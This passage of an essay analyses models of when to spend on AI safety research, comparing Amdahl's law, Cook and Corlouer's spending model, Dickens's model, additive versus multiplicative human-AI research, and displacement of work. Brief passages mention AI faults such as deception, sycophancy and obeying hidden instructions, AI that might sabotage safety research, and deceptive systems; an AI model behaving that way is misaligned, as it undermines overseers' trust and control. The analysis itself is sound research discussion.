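where *p* is the share of the work that people can do in parallel. This is Amdahl's law. Suppose a research programme would take one person 50 years, and a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence. A hundred people could finish in about five and a half years, but no number of people could finish in less than five.

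With an exponent of 0.3, a hundred people would take almost 13 years, but a million could finish in under ten months. So the exponent predicts slower research than Amdahl's law does for groups of ordinary size, and unrealistically fast research for extremely large ones. More importantly, Amdahl's law gives a latest date for starting, which Ord could not estimate and the research equation does not provide.

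Gan's model of a single AI company has a minimum time for safety research, because safety learning depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, which can't exceed 100 percent. In the main scenario, the company needs enough safety knowledge to cut the danger from its final model by a factor of about 57, which takes at least 17.2 months even with all its computing power on safety. The limit on delay allows 30 months for the whole period, so the company can keep its promises on both safety and delay only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. A regulator could use this minimum time as a measure of serial depth, although it comes from the assumption about shares, not from a list of research steps.

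#### The parameter called "serial"

Cook and Corlouer use "serial" for a different quantity, the exponent α. If α is negative, research gets more expensive as the stock of research grows, perhaps because few problems remain and only a few people can solve them. At α = −0.5, doubling the stock cuts the progress from a given budget by 29 percent. If α is positive, research gets cheaper as the stock grows, perhaps because earlier work has divided the problem into parts that many people can work on at once. At α = 0.5, doubling the stock raises the progress from a given budget by 41 percent.

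This describes how the cost changes with what people already know, and has nothing to do with how long the steps take. Leaving out depreciation, the research equation can be rearranged as

R^(1−α) = R(0)^(1−α) + (1 − α) × (the sum of x_R^0.3 over all years so far)

The timing of spending affects only the sum on the right, which does not contain α. So for any α, ten years of steady spending give a sum five times as large as one year of concentrated spending, and the ten years don't need to be consecutive. The value of α affects how much research a given sum produces. Starting from very little research, a sum five times as large yields about 3 times as much research if α is −0.5, and 25 times as much if α is 0.5.

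When they varied α, both the "highly serial" and the "highly parallelizable" settings led to more early spending than the default of 0. They found the parallel result less surprising and left the serial one for later work.

The rearranged equation suggests that a positive α makes the steep part of the success curve easier to reach, much as a larger endowment does. With a negative α, additional work adds less and less, roughly as in the easy case, where the funder should spend more at first if the median date is 2040. I would treat this as a guess until someone checks it with the notebook, and the computation could still contain an error.

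Changing the exponent on yearly spending is a better way to test whether serial research favours an early start. In the simplified formula, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.15 raises the best rate from 4.7 to 5.4 percent for a 2040 median, but lowers it from 11.6 to 11.0 percent for a 2030 median. A lower exponent means stronger diminishing returns, which favour even spending, so the best rate rises if it would otherwise be slow and falls if it would otherwise be fast. Cook and Corlouer report that *weaker* diminishing returns raise the best rate, and call this unsurprising. In the simplified formula, that holds only if *h* + *d* is larger than *r*, which requires AI to be likely soon.

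### How far to trust the schedules

The sensitivity tests mostly change one input, or a few related ones, at a time. The model has about 40 inputs, many of them quick guesses, and testing every combination of just a high and a low value for each would take about a trillion runs. A surprising pattern in the schedules could also come from the solver, which may not find the best schedule. The reported gains over the simple plan are still valid lower bounds within the model, since a better schedule would only increase them.

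The size of the endowment is a more specific problem. Cook and Corlouer based it on the wealth of the effective altruism community, which they estimated at $32.3 billion as of 6 October 2022. Of that, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of the article's publication. Without his wealth, the total is $15.3 billion, and the 15 percent they assign to AI is about $2.3 billion, compared with the $4 billion they used.

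The growth estimate has the same problem. They took the community's wealth to have risen from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022, and used a growth rate of 20 percent a year. A rise to $15.3 billion over the same period would be only about 6 percent a year. In their tests, a smaller endowment and slower growth each reduce the best spending rate. But even with 5 percent growth, they found that the best rate was higher than the community's spending rate at the time.

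A rerun added on 29 November 2022 treats nearly all the inputs as uncertain. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the inputs many times, to look for the plan that does best on average. Investment returns also vary at random, so the funder can lose money. Among plans that spend a fixed share every year, the best spent 4 to 6 percent. When the share changes once, in 2030, the best plan spent about 8 percent a year before then and 6 percent after. The article warns that these results come from few samples.

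These rates are much lower than most of those in the main table, where the lowest clear figure is 10 percent. Part of the difference is that a fixed plan must suit all later decades as well as the first, and the rerun also allows spending after a warning. But the bottom of the range equals the 4 percent plan that the article gave as its example of spending too slowly. The rerun still supports the conclusion that funders were spending too little in 2022, though only by a few percentage points, and it does not support the conclusion that they should spend a quarter or a third of their capital each year.

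Precise forecasts of when AI will arrive matter less than one might expect. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) applies the same model to a funder who is unsure whether the median date is 2027 or 2039. Changing the probability of the earlier forecast by less than 10 percentage points, or from 40 to 60 percent, has almost no effect on how well the best schedule does. Going from near certainty in 2039 to near certainty in 2027, and changing the schedule to match, raises U by 40 percent, while the opposite change raises it by 20 percent. Yet Cook writes that people who are very confident in early AI have more to gain from better forecasts than those very confident in later dates, which does not fit these two figures.

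### Why Dickens gets slower spending

Dickens's 2021 model gives lower spending rates than most of those in the main table. With a median date of 2050, the best rate peaks at 3 percent a year. With a median 100 years away, donors should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. Even with a median ten years away, they should spend only 5 percent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 percent after that.

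The donors in this model value the money they have left after AI arrives. If AI goes well, their benefit is the logarithm of that money, and if it goes badly they get nothing. Dickens first tried a version that only minimised the chance of extinction, as Cook and Corlouer do. The optimal spending rate in that version was much higher, and under some conditions the donors would at some point spend everything they had. Dickens rejected it as trivial, because people who can spend money on only one thing should obviously spend a lot on it.

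Part of the gap between the recommended rates of 5 and 35 percent comes from a disagreement about values. A foundation that also funds global health, or that expects its money to be useful after AI arrives, should save more than one that cares only about AI safety. Someone who read only the recommended rates would think the two articles disagreed about AI forecasts.

Their assumptions about research also differ. Dickens assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so a single decade's budget has no diminishing returns and no research has to wait for earlier results. When AI is a century away, his donors save everything for 50 years. Adding either diminishing returns or steps that must be done in order would give them a reason to start earlier.

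Actual spending has risen a lot since 2022. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is over a quarter of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed the whole community had for AI. Available capital has presumably changed too, so funders may not be spending a quarter of it each year. But advice to spend more than in 2022 no longer gives much guidance on whether to increase spending from its current level.

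### What someone could have worked out in words

The finding that funders should spend faster if AI is coming sooner belongs in category (a). Dickens presents the calculation as a check on that intuition, and the result matches it.

The reversal with difficulty is a good example of (c). No earlier essay mentions it, and the reason for it is easy to follow once seen. People who think AI safety is very hard disagree about whether that is a reason to act urgently or to build up resources, and the model shows that the answer can depend on when AI arrives. The result is less useful as advice, because few funders know the difficulty well enough to apply it.

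The effect of a warning also belongs in (c). The explanation is that preparation makes an emergency response more effective. Anyone could have said this without a model, but apparently nobody had applied it to the timing of safety spending. The result for "serial" research should not count as evidence for either side until someone explains it.

The models have clarified serial depth less than they might have. Ord stated the idea in words, and the exponent 0.3 quantifies one part of it, so it belongs in (b). He left open how many years before AI the research has to start. Answering that requires an estimate of how many steps there are and how long each takes, and none of the spending models uses such an estimate as an input.

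In the model in Gan's companion paper, the danger builds up month by month, so safety knowledge gained early protects against more of it. In the main scenario, taking computing power from customers and using more of it for safety at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model doesn't have this reason to start early, because only preparedness on the day AI arrives makes a difference.

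## Whether present work adds to, multiplies or replaces later work

The claim that later work will substitute for today's safety research can mean either that AI systems will do so much research that the human contribution will hardly matter, or that other people would have done today's work anyway. Either can be true without the other. Future AI systems might rely heavily on a human result that another group would have published a month later. It is also possible that nobody else would have found a result, but that it is trivial compared with what AI systems produce.

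### Adding and multiplying

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's 2025 forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two ways human and AI research could combine. In the additive model, making AI safe takes a certain amount of research, and people and AI each do some of it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge research that AI carries out, much as a professor supervises graduate students. The better people understand the subject, the more useful research they get from the AI.

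The post has no equations, but they are easy to supply. If H is the human contribution and A is the contribution of AI, total research is

- H + A in the additive model
- H × A in the multiplicative model.

Suppose H is 10 and A is 1,000. One more unit of H raises the sum from 1,010 to 1,011, or 0.1 percent, but it raises the product from 10,000 to 11,000, or 10 percent. Under logarithmic returns, the value of a unit depends on the percentage increase it produces, so a unit of human work is worth about a hundred times as much in the multiplicative model as in the additive one.

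Gietelink Oldenziel adds that research experience gained today will be worth ten times as much once AI does most of the research. That may be true of the amount of research the experience produces, but under logarithmic returns it isn't true of the chance of success, because one more unit of H raises the product by 10 percent whether A is 1 or 1,000. If human and AI work multiply, human work still matters when AI does most of the research, but it is no more valuable than it would be if AI could do none.

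H also means something different in each model. In the sum it is finished research, and in the product it is the understanding of the people who will supervise AI. A paper that no supervisor has absorbed increases the sum but not the product. A failed project adds no finished research, but it still increases the product if it taught someone to recognise bad arguments. When a commenter asked whether today's research is mainly a way to train researchers, Gietelink Oldenziel replied that the training and the findings both seem significant.

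If a reader gives the multiplicative model only a 10 percent chance of being right, the expected gain from one more unit of H is still 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 1.1 percent. That is about eleven times the 0.1 percent gain under the additive model, so even a small chance that the multiplicative model is right can largely determine the decision.

### The cases in between

Economists have a standard formula that covers both models and everything between them:

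total = (½H^ρ + ½A^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Cook and Corlouer use the same kind of formula to combine research and influence, and ρ again sets how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows how much one more unit of H raises the total, starting from H = 10.

| ρ | How the inputs combine | Gain if A = 1,000 | Gain if A = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They add | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | Each is an imperfect replacement for the other | 0.9% | 0.3% |
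| Close to 0 | They multiply | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| −1 | The scarcer one limits the total | 9.9% | 10% |

The gain in the third row is 4.9 percent rather than 10 because the formula approaches the square root of H × A. Doubling both inputs therefore doubles the total instead of quadrupling it.

The last two columns show that as AI research grows, human work becomes less important if ρ is positive and slightly more important if ρ is negative. Gietelink Oldenziel writes that the human capacity to oversee and judge research increasingly becomes the key bottleneck. A negative ρ fits that description better than H × A, where neither input is a bottleneck because doubling AI makes up for halving human understanding.

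The value of ρ could also change. In an essay on automating alignment research (research on making AI systems behave as intended), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer meaningfully help ensure that the research is safe and good. He argues that AI could match top human experts at this research before hand-off, while people still check the results. Human understanding might limit progress during that period and be nearly irrelevant afterward, so the value of that understanding depends partly on how long the period lasts.

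A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post argues that people should work on oversight, meaning methods for monitoring and checking AI, rather than study a particular problem so they can supervise AI's work on it later. The commenter doubts that a shortage of expert supervisors will hold research back for long. In the commenter's view, the larger obstacle would be that the most capable systems are too dangerous to use, and better oversight would let people use them on every problem.

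In the formula H × A, that is an argument for raising A, but a 10 percent rise in H would increase the product by as much as a 10 percent rise in A. So under the multiplicative model, people should raise whichever input they can increase by the larger percentage. The model doesn't show that they should study the problems themselves.

Gietelink Oldenziel objects that nobody can say how much oversight makes a system safe enough to use, because expert estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from 0.0001 to 99 percent and only fundamental research would narrow that range. The commenter replies that experts would disagree far less about a particular system used in a particular way.

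Another commenter finds language models useful only on subjects they almost know already, because otherwise they can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. The commenter calls the models a competence multiplier and adds that some people's competence is negative. In the multiplicative model, more AI makes the product worse if H is negative, whereas in the additive model a confused supervisor does the same limited damage however much AI there is.

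### Whether most of the useful work will happen at crunch time

Gietelink Oldenziel traces the additive model to a view he hears occasionally, that most of the relevant safety work will happen at *crunch time* and that work done now is marginal. He uses the term for the period just before or during the arrival of very capable AI, whereas Cook and Corlouer's article uses it for a period of heavy spending. He thinks many campaigners for a pause in AI development assume something similar, because a temporary pause helps most if research will go faster later.

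In one detailed version of the view, 90 percent of the useful work happens after a company trains the first AI system that could cause a catastrophe and before it first uses that system internally. Until such a system exists, experiments have to use weaker ones as stand-ins. Once it exists, few safety researchers will have access to it, and each day of delay could cost the company a billion dollars in revenue.

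In the additive model, a unit of research is worth the same whenever somebody does it, as long as it is finished before the world needs it. A huge contribution from AI therefore reduces the value of human hours equally today and at crunch time, so the 90 percent figure does not by itself make work today less valuable than work at crunch time. The case for waiting depends on how much research an hour produces at each date.

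People who hold this version of the view think it is worth spending months now to save days or even hours at crunch time, for example by building tools that researchers can reuse or by learning which technique to try first. If a month of 20 working days saves one day, an hour now is worth a twentieth of an hour then. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, this is a relevance factor of 0.05, half of Ord's guess of 0.1.

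Present work may still be worthwhile even with such a low factor, because nobody can store this month's hours for use at crunch time. The choice is between using the month to save one very scarce day then and using it to produce something else, such as recruits or money.

One critic of the estimate argues that experiments on weak stand-ins can do harm, which would make the relevance factor negative, because researchers may enter crunch time with confident wrong ideas and miss a fatal problem. Another thinks that an hour of particularly good research today is worth as much as an hour of research at crunch time. A third doubts that there will be a distinct crunch time, because companies may keep adding and replacing components, and the whole system may become dangerous without anyone noticing when.

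### Unfinished research as a starting point for AI

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people should still start research they have no hope of finishing before powerful AI arrives, because AIs could continue it. People can direct AIs well only along lines of research that somebody already understands, so without this early work they would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgment about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to theory with few immediate uses, such as the study of how ideal agents make decisions.

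This argument doesn't depend on the multiplicative model, because human work can also be what Ord calls course setting, here for AI labour. Suppose AI will do 1,000 units of research, and a human outline raises the chance that 100 of them go to a promising approach from 10 to 20 percent. The outline then moves an expected 10 units of AI research to that approach, even if it took only one unit of work to write and saved no AI work.

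The replies mostly concern whether AI would take up the work. One commenter points out that company leaders, or AI systems they defer to, will decide what their AI researchers study, so an agenda without credibility among those leaders could go unpursued. Another replies that outside researchers can direct the AI themselves as long as at least one leading company sells access to its models. The first commenter's concern would still apply if companies kept most of their computing power for their own research.

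A more sceptical respondent accepts that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but guesses that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. The respondent adds that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas, and that theorists have a motive to believe Nesov's argument.

The case for preparing now is stronger for work that AI cannot easily speed up. One commenter notes that research on ageing needs data on slow processes, which people have to collect over many years, and that more of those data would help any AI that takes over the analysis. Another commenter suggests delaying engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap.

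### What AI had done by 2026

Experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, test part of the disagreement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten known faults in small language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), deception, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

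For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agent then shared the result with the other agents. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed across three to five benchmarks. The evaluator rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and the agents never saw the test questions.

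For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the original model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from their scores and keep the best of roughly 150 methods, while the researchers had one attempt and no feedback.

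A second comparison is more directly relevant to the multiplicative model. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea, which the agents had to try first and could then improve or abandon. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

The additive model predicts this result, since one idea among about 150 is less than 1 percent of the effort. If human direction multiplied what the agents achieved, the runs with human ideas should have done better. So the experiment is evidence against the multiplicative model for one kind of human contribution, choosing where to start, on problems with good measures of success.

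It doesn't show that the agents could do without human work, because both groups read the same survey of earlier research and people had created the benchmarks. Without the survey, agents working on sycophancy closed 20.7 percent of the gap instead of 29.4 percent, though each figure comes from a single run. When the agents aimed at only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise.

The experiment also supports Nesov's claim that existing research steers AI, and the worry that it could do so too strongly. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95 percent of the methods belonged to one family of training methods.

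An earlier experiment gave a different result about directions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. In five days, the agents recovered 97 percent of the performance lost by not having correct answers to train on. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23 percent.

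Agents that each started with a distinct research direction improved faster and achieved better final results than agents without one. The benefit may have come from the variety of the directions rather than their quality, since the agents without them soon settled on a few similar approaches. Detailed workflows written by people often made the agents perform worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production-scale model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

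They conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If they are right, a person's idea for a training method only adds to what AI produces, while a good benchmark designed by a person multiplies it, so a model should not represent all human work with a single H.

Carlsmith's essay distinguishes research that tries to improve a number, ordinary science that people can check by experiment or proof, and conceptual research that they can evaluate only by thinking about it. It suggests that people are hardest to replace in conceptual research and easiest to replace in the first kind, which includes the Anthropic experiments.

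On harder problems, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated researchers could produce a convincing solution with a critical error that neither people nor AI notice, even if no AI system tried to sabotage the work. Where human judgment is the only safeguard, more automated research without better judgment would mostly add unchecked results, which corresponds to a negative ρ. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to such problems. Their paper's title mentions only "well-characterized" failures, but the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is broader.

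### If AI speeds up capability research first

A large A helps only if it arrives in time. One informal forecast compares five areas of safety research with five areas of research that makes AI more capable, to predict which kind of research will first become ten times faster with AI's help. Its author, who spent about a week on it, scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combining personal judgments with ratings from AI models. Capability research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21, so capability research would probably speed up first. Alignment theory scored lowest of the ten areas, at 4.04.

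In the forecast, safety research lags furthest behind on clear feedback. But in the weighted scores, that disadvantage is almost offset because a lack of computing power limits safety research less. Nearly all of the gap comes from other factors, mainly that safety research needs more original insight, that deceptive AI might sabotage it, and that companies have less financial reason to automate it. The order would reverse if computing power counted a little more than twice as much, so the forecast is weak evidence.

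Suppose the forecast is right, and only 50 of the expected 1,000 units of AI safety research arrive before they are needed. One more unit of human work then adds 1.7 percent to the total in the additive model, instead of 0.1 percent. In the multiplicative model it still adds 10 percent. The forecast therefore makes the choice between the models less important, though it does not show which one is correct.

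### Whether others would have done the work anyway

Suppose one unit of work done now changes other people's later work by *e* units. Total work then changes by 1 + *e* units.

- If *e* is above 0, the unit attracts more work, which is field growth.
- If *e* is 0, everyone else carries on as before, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model.
- If *e* is −1, others do one unit less, and the total does not change. This is full displacement.

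In Cotton-Barratt's second model, a unit of work in a field that will grow tenfold has an *e* of 9. Neither of the 2015 models allows a negative *e*, although Ord had already noted that one way early research loses value is that others would have done it anyway. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a single funder controls all the money and so cannot displace anyone else.

Displacement is worse when early work is poorly aimed. If an hour of work today has a relevance of 0.1 and the later work it displaces would have been fully relevant, displacing six minutes of that work cancels the benefit.

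### The value of having a result earlier

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that the value of a discovery is only the value of having the information earlier than people otherwise would have. By this standard, proving a famous theorem achieves little if someone else would soon have proved it and nobody needs it urgently. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom advises people to leave timeless questions to later, better-equipped thinkers and to work on questions with a deadline, such as AI safety.

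The number *e* measures how much work others drop but not when they would have done it. Suppose a researcher finds something today that another group would have found in five years. The displacement is complete, but the early result still matters if AI arrives within those five years. Ord thinks the chance of that is about 1 in 5, so the result keeps about a fifth of the value it would have if nobody else would ever have found it.

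Under logarithmic returns, present work that displaces later work can keep much more of its value. In the earlier example, where AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 40, an extra year of work now was worth 0.0055, and 0.005 of that came from the case where AI arrives in 10 years. If the extra year displaces a year of someone else's work two decades from now, it is still worth 0.005, only 9 percent less. If it displaces a year of work in the first decade, it is worth nothing. The loss from displacement therefore depends on when others would have done the work, as well as whether they would have done it.

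In *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who largely agrees with Bostrom, describes a problem with the definition. Two groups announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose that they worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing, and that if neither group had existed, the proof would have taken another ten years. Under the definition, each group's work was worthless, because the other group would have delivered the proof on the same day, but together the two groups gave mathematics the result ten years early.

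The same problem can affect safety research. If several teams each conclude that the others make them redundant, and all stop, nobody does the work. A funder who supports all the teams should ask what would happen without any of them, while one person choosing a job can reasonably ask only what would happen if they didn't take it.

A commenter on Häggström's post argues that in practice people rarely know when they will need a result. Google's original search method, for example, relied on a theorem about a hundred years old. Finding the theorem fifty years later would have made no difference, but finding it two hundred years later would have.

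### Work that companies would pay for

A forum post from September 2026 argues that much of today's safety work replaces work that AI companies would otherwise fund themselves. Companies have commercial reasons to make their products safe, since harmful behaviour damages their brands and can lead to lawsuits or regulation. A company will therefore fund safety work until another dollar spent on it earns no more than another dollar spent on making AI more capable. If outsiders supply commercially useful safety work for free, the company needs to fund less of its own and can spend the savings on capability research.

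A small model gives the amount. Suppose a company divides a budget M between safety, *s*, and capability research, M − *s*, and outsiders supply an amount *g* of equally useful safety work. If its commercial benefit is b × ln(s + g) + c × ln(M − s), its best choice is

s = (bM − cg)/(b + c)

Each unit of safety work from outside lowers the company's own safety spending by c/(b + c). If the company would otherwise spend 5 percent of its budget on safety, this reduction is 0.95, so *e* is −0.95. In effect, the company treats the free work as extra income and spends 5 percent of it on safety.

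The result depends on how the two kinds of work combine. If the company benefits from the product of its own safety work *s* and outside work *g*, instead of their sum, its best choice of *s* does not depend on *g*, and nothing is displaced. If the two complement each other more strongly than in the product case, outside work leads the company to spend more on safety. An outside group that invents a training method the company would have developed itself may therefore add almost nothing overall, because the company cuts its own safety work in response, while a group that builds a benchmark for the company's AI researchers may cause no such cut.

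The post makes exceptions for work with little commercial use, such as policy advocacy and ambitious research aimed specifically at preventing extinction. It also gives a reason to do commercially useful work: people who care about extinction may do it better. Someone who only wants good scores might hide a problem and leave behind a deceptive AI system.

Another objection is that a company that spends nothing on safety has nothing to cut, so it gets the full benefit of public research. Companies may also react slowly, and outside work done before they adjust their spending has most of its effect early, when displacement reduces that effect least.

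The post also describes a less direct form of displacement. Visible failures lead companies and governments to put more effort into safety, so work that prevents those failures may reduce later effort. Their response can also lag. In the post's account, OpenAI's safety effort did not keep up as AI became more capable, which made failures more likely, and a serious incident involving its AI agents and the company Hugging Face followed. But preventing failures also prevents harm, and governments may respond to a failure too weakly or too strongly. The post does not estimate the size of this displacement, and *e* could be anywhere from slightly negative to below −1.

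Low displacement has a drawback for anyone relying on Nesov's argument. Companies are least likely to duplicate research they have no commercial interest in, but they are also least likely to have their own AI researchers continue it. People doing this research may need independent access to capable AI, or evidence that persuades companies to take an interest.

### How much of this needed equations

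The distinction between adding and multiplying belongs in category (a). The additive and multiplicative models are barely more than prose, and Gietelink Oldenziel calls them highly simplified and offers no way to measure H or A. The general formula with ρ would move the distinction into (b), because it separates an input that multiplies the total from one that limits it. His description conflates the two.

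Cook and Corlouer's 2022 research equation already allowed early research to either add to or multiply what later spending produces. If depreciation is left out, it adds when α is 0 and multiplies when α is 1. But they present α as a measure of how serial research is, and their model does not separate human research from AI research.

Displacement also belongs in (a). Ord, Bostrom and the 2026 post all explain it in words. A negative *e* would fit easily into Cotton-Barratt's formula and would have shown that work others would have done anyway can keep most of its value if they would have done it much later.

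## Distinctions the models merge or leave out

An author writing an equation has to choose a few quantities and count everything else under one of them. This can merge things that were kept separate in earlier prose, as it does at least three times in Cook and Corlouer's model.

### Papers, people and safe models in one stock

The model's stock of research combines technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers, and safe AI models that the funder controls and could deploy. Ord did not discuss safe models, but he separated research on a specific risk from training and recruiting because he thought the research was better done late and the other two early. In the model, the same spending buys knowledge, researchers, and safe models at the same price, so no schedule in it can put training first and research later.

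Suppose training a researcher costs as much as three units of research, and the researcher then adds half a unit a year beyond what their salary would otherwise buy. Training is the better choice if AI is more than six years away. The model can't produce this threshold, because trained researchers and finished papers both count simply as units of research. Depending on the exponent α, existing research can lower the cost of new research, and Cook and Corlouer mention attracting talent as one possible reason. But a unit of finished papers then lowers the cost exactly as much as a unit of new researchers.

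The three components also lose value at different speeds. Suppose a third of the stock has a half-life of 40 years, a third 10 years and a third 2 years. Then 46 percent of the value is left after ten years and 24 percent after thirty. A single depreciation rate that matches the ten-year figure would leave only 10 percent after thirty. A model with one rate can therefore lead people who expect AI late to undervalue early work.

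Cook and Corlouer's model also adds a distinction by giving political influence its own stock, whereas Ord listed it under self-improvement. They needed the separate stock to find that a funder might have to buy influence early, while it is cheap.

### Disaster and rescue in one discount rate

Cook and Corlouer discount success by 2 percent a year, so success in 2100 counts for 21 percent as much as success in 2022. The rate accounts for unknown risks and catastrophes other than AI. They say it can also account for the possibility that other people make AI safe, which would make the funder's work redundant, but they warn that this use has problems. The funder in the model would not anticipate somebody else solving the problem, whereas a real funder probably would.

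Combining disaster and rescue doesn't change the best spending schedule, because the funder's work makes no difference after either one. But the outlook for the world is very different. Suppose AI arrives in 2050 and the funder's preparation gives a 50 percent chance of success. By then the discount has removed 43 percent of the weight. If all of that represents other catastrophes, the chance of a good outcome is 29 percent, but if it all represents rescue, the chance is 71 percent.

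The reason for the discount also affects what else to fund. Someone worried about engineered pandemics might move money to biosecurity, while someone who expects academics to solve AI safety might help the academics.

A separate problem is that nobody knows the yearly rate of the unknown risks. The 90 percent interval for the discount rate runs from 0.5 to 5 percent. If the two ends are equally likely, success in 2100 should count for 35 percent as much as success in 2022, not 21 percent. Averaging the wrong quantity changes the answer here, as it does with the total amount of work in Cotton-Barratt's first model.

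### No variable for course setting

Ord guessed that course setting, which is work to find a better direction, could produce ten times as much value. Cotton-Barratt mentions course setting near the start of the 2015 report, but its equations contain only probability, relevance, total work and past work.

Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out course setting, because the funder knows every equation and input from the start and has only to learn when AI will arrive. Ord gave writing his essay as an example of course setting, and building a timing model is another. The model therefore can't be used to judge whether building it was a good use of time.

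Cotton-Barratt's estimates are still enough to put a rough value on one part of course setting, finding out whether to spend the next hour on AI-soon or AI-later. If the 25 combinations of the estimates for relevance and total work are equally likely, with the probabilities at their median, someone who knows nothing more should work on AI-soon, but AI-later would be better in six of the combinations. Learning the right combination raises the expected value of the work by about 3 percent if the uncertainty is all about the value of work on AI-soon, and by about 42 percent if it is all about AI-later. The gain is larger in the second case because work on AI-later would sometimes be worth several times as much as work on AI-soon.

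Even a 3 percent gain could justify an investigation. Across 100 researcher-years, that gain is worth three researcher-years, so an investigation that took 0.3 researcher-years would return ten times the time spent on it, the same ratio that Ord guessed. The calculation leaves out the chance of finding an option nobody had listed, and finding one may be the most valuable kind of course setting.

### The omissions that Cook and Corlouer list

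Cook and Corlouer acknowledge much of what they left out and suggest an extension for most of it. They expect the biggest weakness to be the assumption that all research comes from the funder's own spending, so academia contributes nothing. This is especially serious for people who expect AI to arrive late.

One makeshift fix is to let the research stock grow by itself, but it then grows exponentially unless the user also adds something to slow it. Another is to raise the discount rate, which has the problems described above. A better extension would add a term, y_R(t), for the research that other people produce each year. Another suggestion is a completely different model, in which the funder only speeds up progress that would happen anyway.

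They argue that leaving out outside research hardly matters if there is very little of it, and that the funder's schedule hardly matters if there is a great deal. But the cases in between are important because the model's success curve is S-shaped. In the hard case, the funder starts 64 units of preparedness below the middle of the curve. If outsiders supply those 64 units, each unit from the funder is worth 6.5 times as much as it would be without them. If they supply 128, it is worth the same as without them, and beyond that it is worth less. A moderate amount of outside research could therefore be a strong reason for the funder to spend more. A model with a term for outside research would still leave out displacement, because the outsiders would do the same amount whatever the funder did.

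The model also assumes that nothing the funder does can change when AI arrives. This leaves out one of the main uses of influence, winning policies that slow AI development. A simple extension would make the warning period longer for a funder with more influence, and Cook and Corlouer expect this to shift spending towards influence. A harder extension would replace p(t), the probability of AI arriving at time *t*, with p(t, I(t)), so that influence could delay AI. They doubt that funders can delay AI much if it is coming soon, but are less sure about later dates.

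A third assumption is that safety research and AI capabilities don't affect each other. AI assistants may speed up safety research, and heavy spending on safety may draw attention to AI and attract investment in capabilities. Cook and Corlouer suggest modelling the speedup by making research cheaper over time. Alternatively, someone who expects a period with very capable AI tools could assume high returns to research during the model's warning period. The default inputs instead set returns to last-minute research spending close to zero.

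In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, they did not expect this third omission to have a large effect. The effect now looks harder to dismiss, because in Anthropic's 2026 experiments AI agents outperformed human researchers' ideas for fixing well-understood faults.

The model also assumes that returns to spending diminish at the same rate every year. Cook and Corlouer think that returns will diminish less steeply in future, because grantmakers can start new projects and increase the field's capacity to use money. They suggest making returns depend on the previous year's spending, but worry that this would make the model harder to use and perhaps to solve. Coefficient Giving argues for funding organisations early so that they have time to hire. The existing model's spending schedules can't show whether this argument is right, because the model leaves out the effect of earlier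 spending on later returns.

### How capabilities change the safety problem

In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt uses the idea of a *safety tax*, the investment needed to stay safe at a given level of technology, to examine how capabilities and safety are linked. Progress in most technologies does little to change how well people can do research or coordinate. With AI, earlier systems may do much of the research on later ones. The safety tax rises if they automate capability research first and falls if they automate safety research first. AI might also help companies and governments agree to make a large investment in safety.

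Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Earlier systems have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and by the time AI is far beyond human ability, people and AI will probably have worked out much of the theory needed to control it. In between, AI may have automated capability research but not safety research, which is harder to measure and may require more philosophical judgment.

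One commenter is less confident that the danger will fall again, giving only a 30 to 40 percent chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent without special effort from its developers. Cotton-Barratt replies that even the weaker ability to reason well about factual questions that nobody can yet test would make a later loss of control less likely.

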